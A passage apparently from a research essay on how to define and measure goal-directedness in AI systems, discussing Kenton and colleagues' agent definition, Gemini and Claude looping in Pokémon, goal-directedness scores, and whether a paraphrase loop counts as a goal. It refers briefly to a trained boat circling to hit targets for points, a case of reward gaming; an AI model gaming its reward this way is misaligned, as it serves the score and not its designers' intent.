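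The mouse has to be aware of the change, usually through repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained with reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training ends, because it can no longer adapt to such a change. They count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat a thermostat similarly. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching the cooler on in a cold room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap.

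By this definition, the finished boat would generally not be an agent, but the boat together with its training would be. If hitting the targets in the lagoon had lowered the score, training would have produced different behavior. The objection that the boat has only habits is therefore compatible with its circling having served a goal, as long as that goal belongs to the boat and its training together.

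Agents built on language models are harder to classify because they can learn about changes from their context while their weights stay fixed. Gemini adapted when it was trapped in Pokémon, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't adapt even though it noticed its "Beri" loop. A system can thus meet the definition for much of a task and fail to meet it inside a loop. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it functional because it concerns how a system behaves, not what it experiences.

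### Goals that no action can reach

Both approaches depend on someone specifying the possible goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a system's actions fit the hypothesis that it is optimizing a particular result. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this score on a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No path is better than any other, so the search is indistinguishable from wandering, and every path scores zero.

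Gemini's search for the TEA is a real case of this problem. Nothing it did in Pokémon Blue could produce the item, so it would score zero on that goal however hard it searched. Gemini acted as if the game contained the TEA, so one would have to score its actions against a game that does, or against the goal of getting past the guard.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how detailed a goal should be. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. Likewise, the boat's goal could be points, targets in general or three particular targets. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right about the scores, which change with the list of goals. It is less of a problem for the four tests, because we can observe whether an agent tries another route after someone blocks the first, however we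 describe its goal.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates what a model could achieve with the abilities it shows on simpler tasks, then checks how fully it uses them on a larger one, such as arranging blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, and encouraging prompts made only a modest difference. A model can therefore fall short on a task it is able to complete. The smaller OpenThinker3 model may be an example, since it occasionally found the insight for a problem on which it usually looped.

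### Whether a loop can be its own goal

There is a serious argument that a loop can be a goal in itself. People often infer an animal's goal from how it returns to the same result after being disturbed, and some loops do this too. Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system on this basis, as one that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a broad range of starting states, despite disturbances on the way.

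A limit cycle with a large basin of attraction fits this definition if we count the states on the cycle as the target states. The paraphrase cycle mostly survived such disturbances, so by this definition the paraphrasing system is optimizing for the alternation. The definition doesn't require the system to represent its target, or anyone to have chosen it.

But a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also fits the definition. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts to define the term include such cases, which it calls boring. A ball comes back after a push because the slope still leads down to the same place. If a wall blocks the slope, the ball stops against it, whereas a hungry mouse would look for a way around. Returning to a state shows that the usual means still work from a new position. If the system has a goal, it should also find other means when the usual ones stop working.

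This can be hard to judge. Always choosing the most probable permitted rewrite would produce the three-step paraphrase cycle without any step being taken in order to reach the next, even though the cycle looks like a detour around a blocked route.

A better test would change what the model's output leads to. Suppose the program always replaced one paraphrase with an unrelated sentence before the next round, and the model's input included a record of earlier rounds showing this. The model should start to avoid that paraphrase if it were trying to keep the alternation going, but there would be no reason to expect this if it were only writing the most probable rewrite.

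Flexibility is a matter of degree, and a large enough set of reflexes could imitate it in any limited set of situations. The evidence for a goal therefore grows with the variety of obstacles a system can get around. A cycle that continues after a few words are edited is only weak evidence of a goal.
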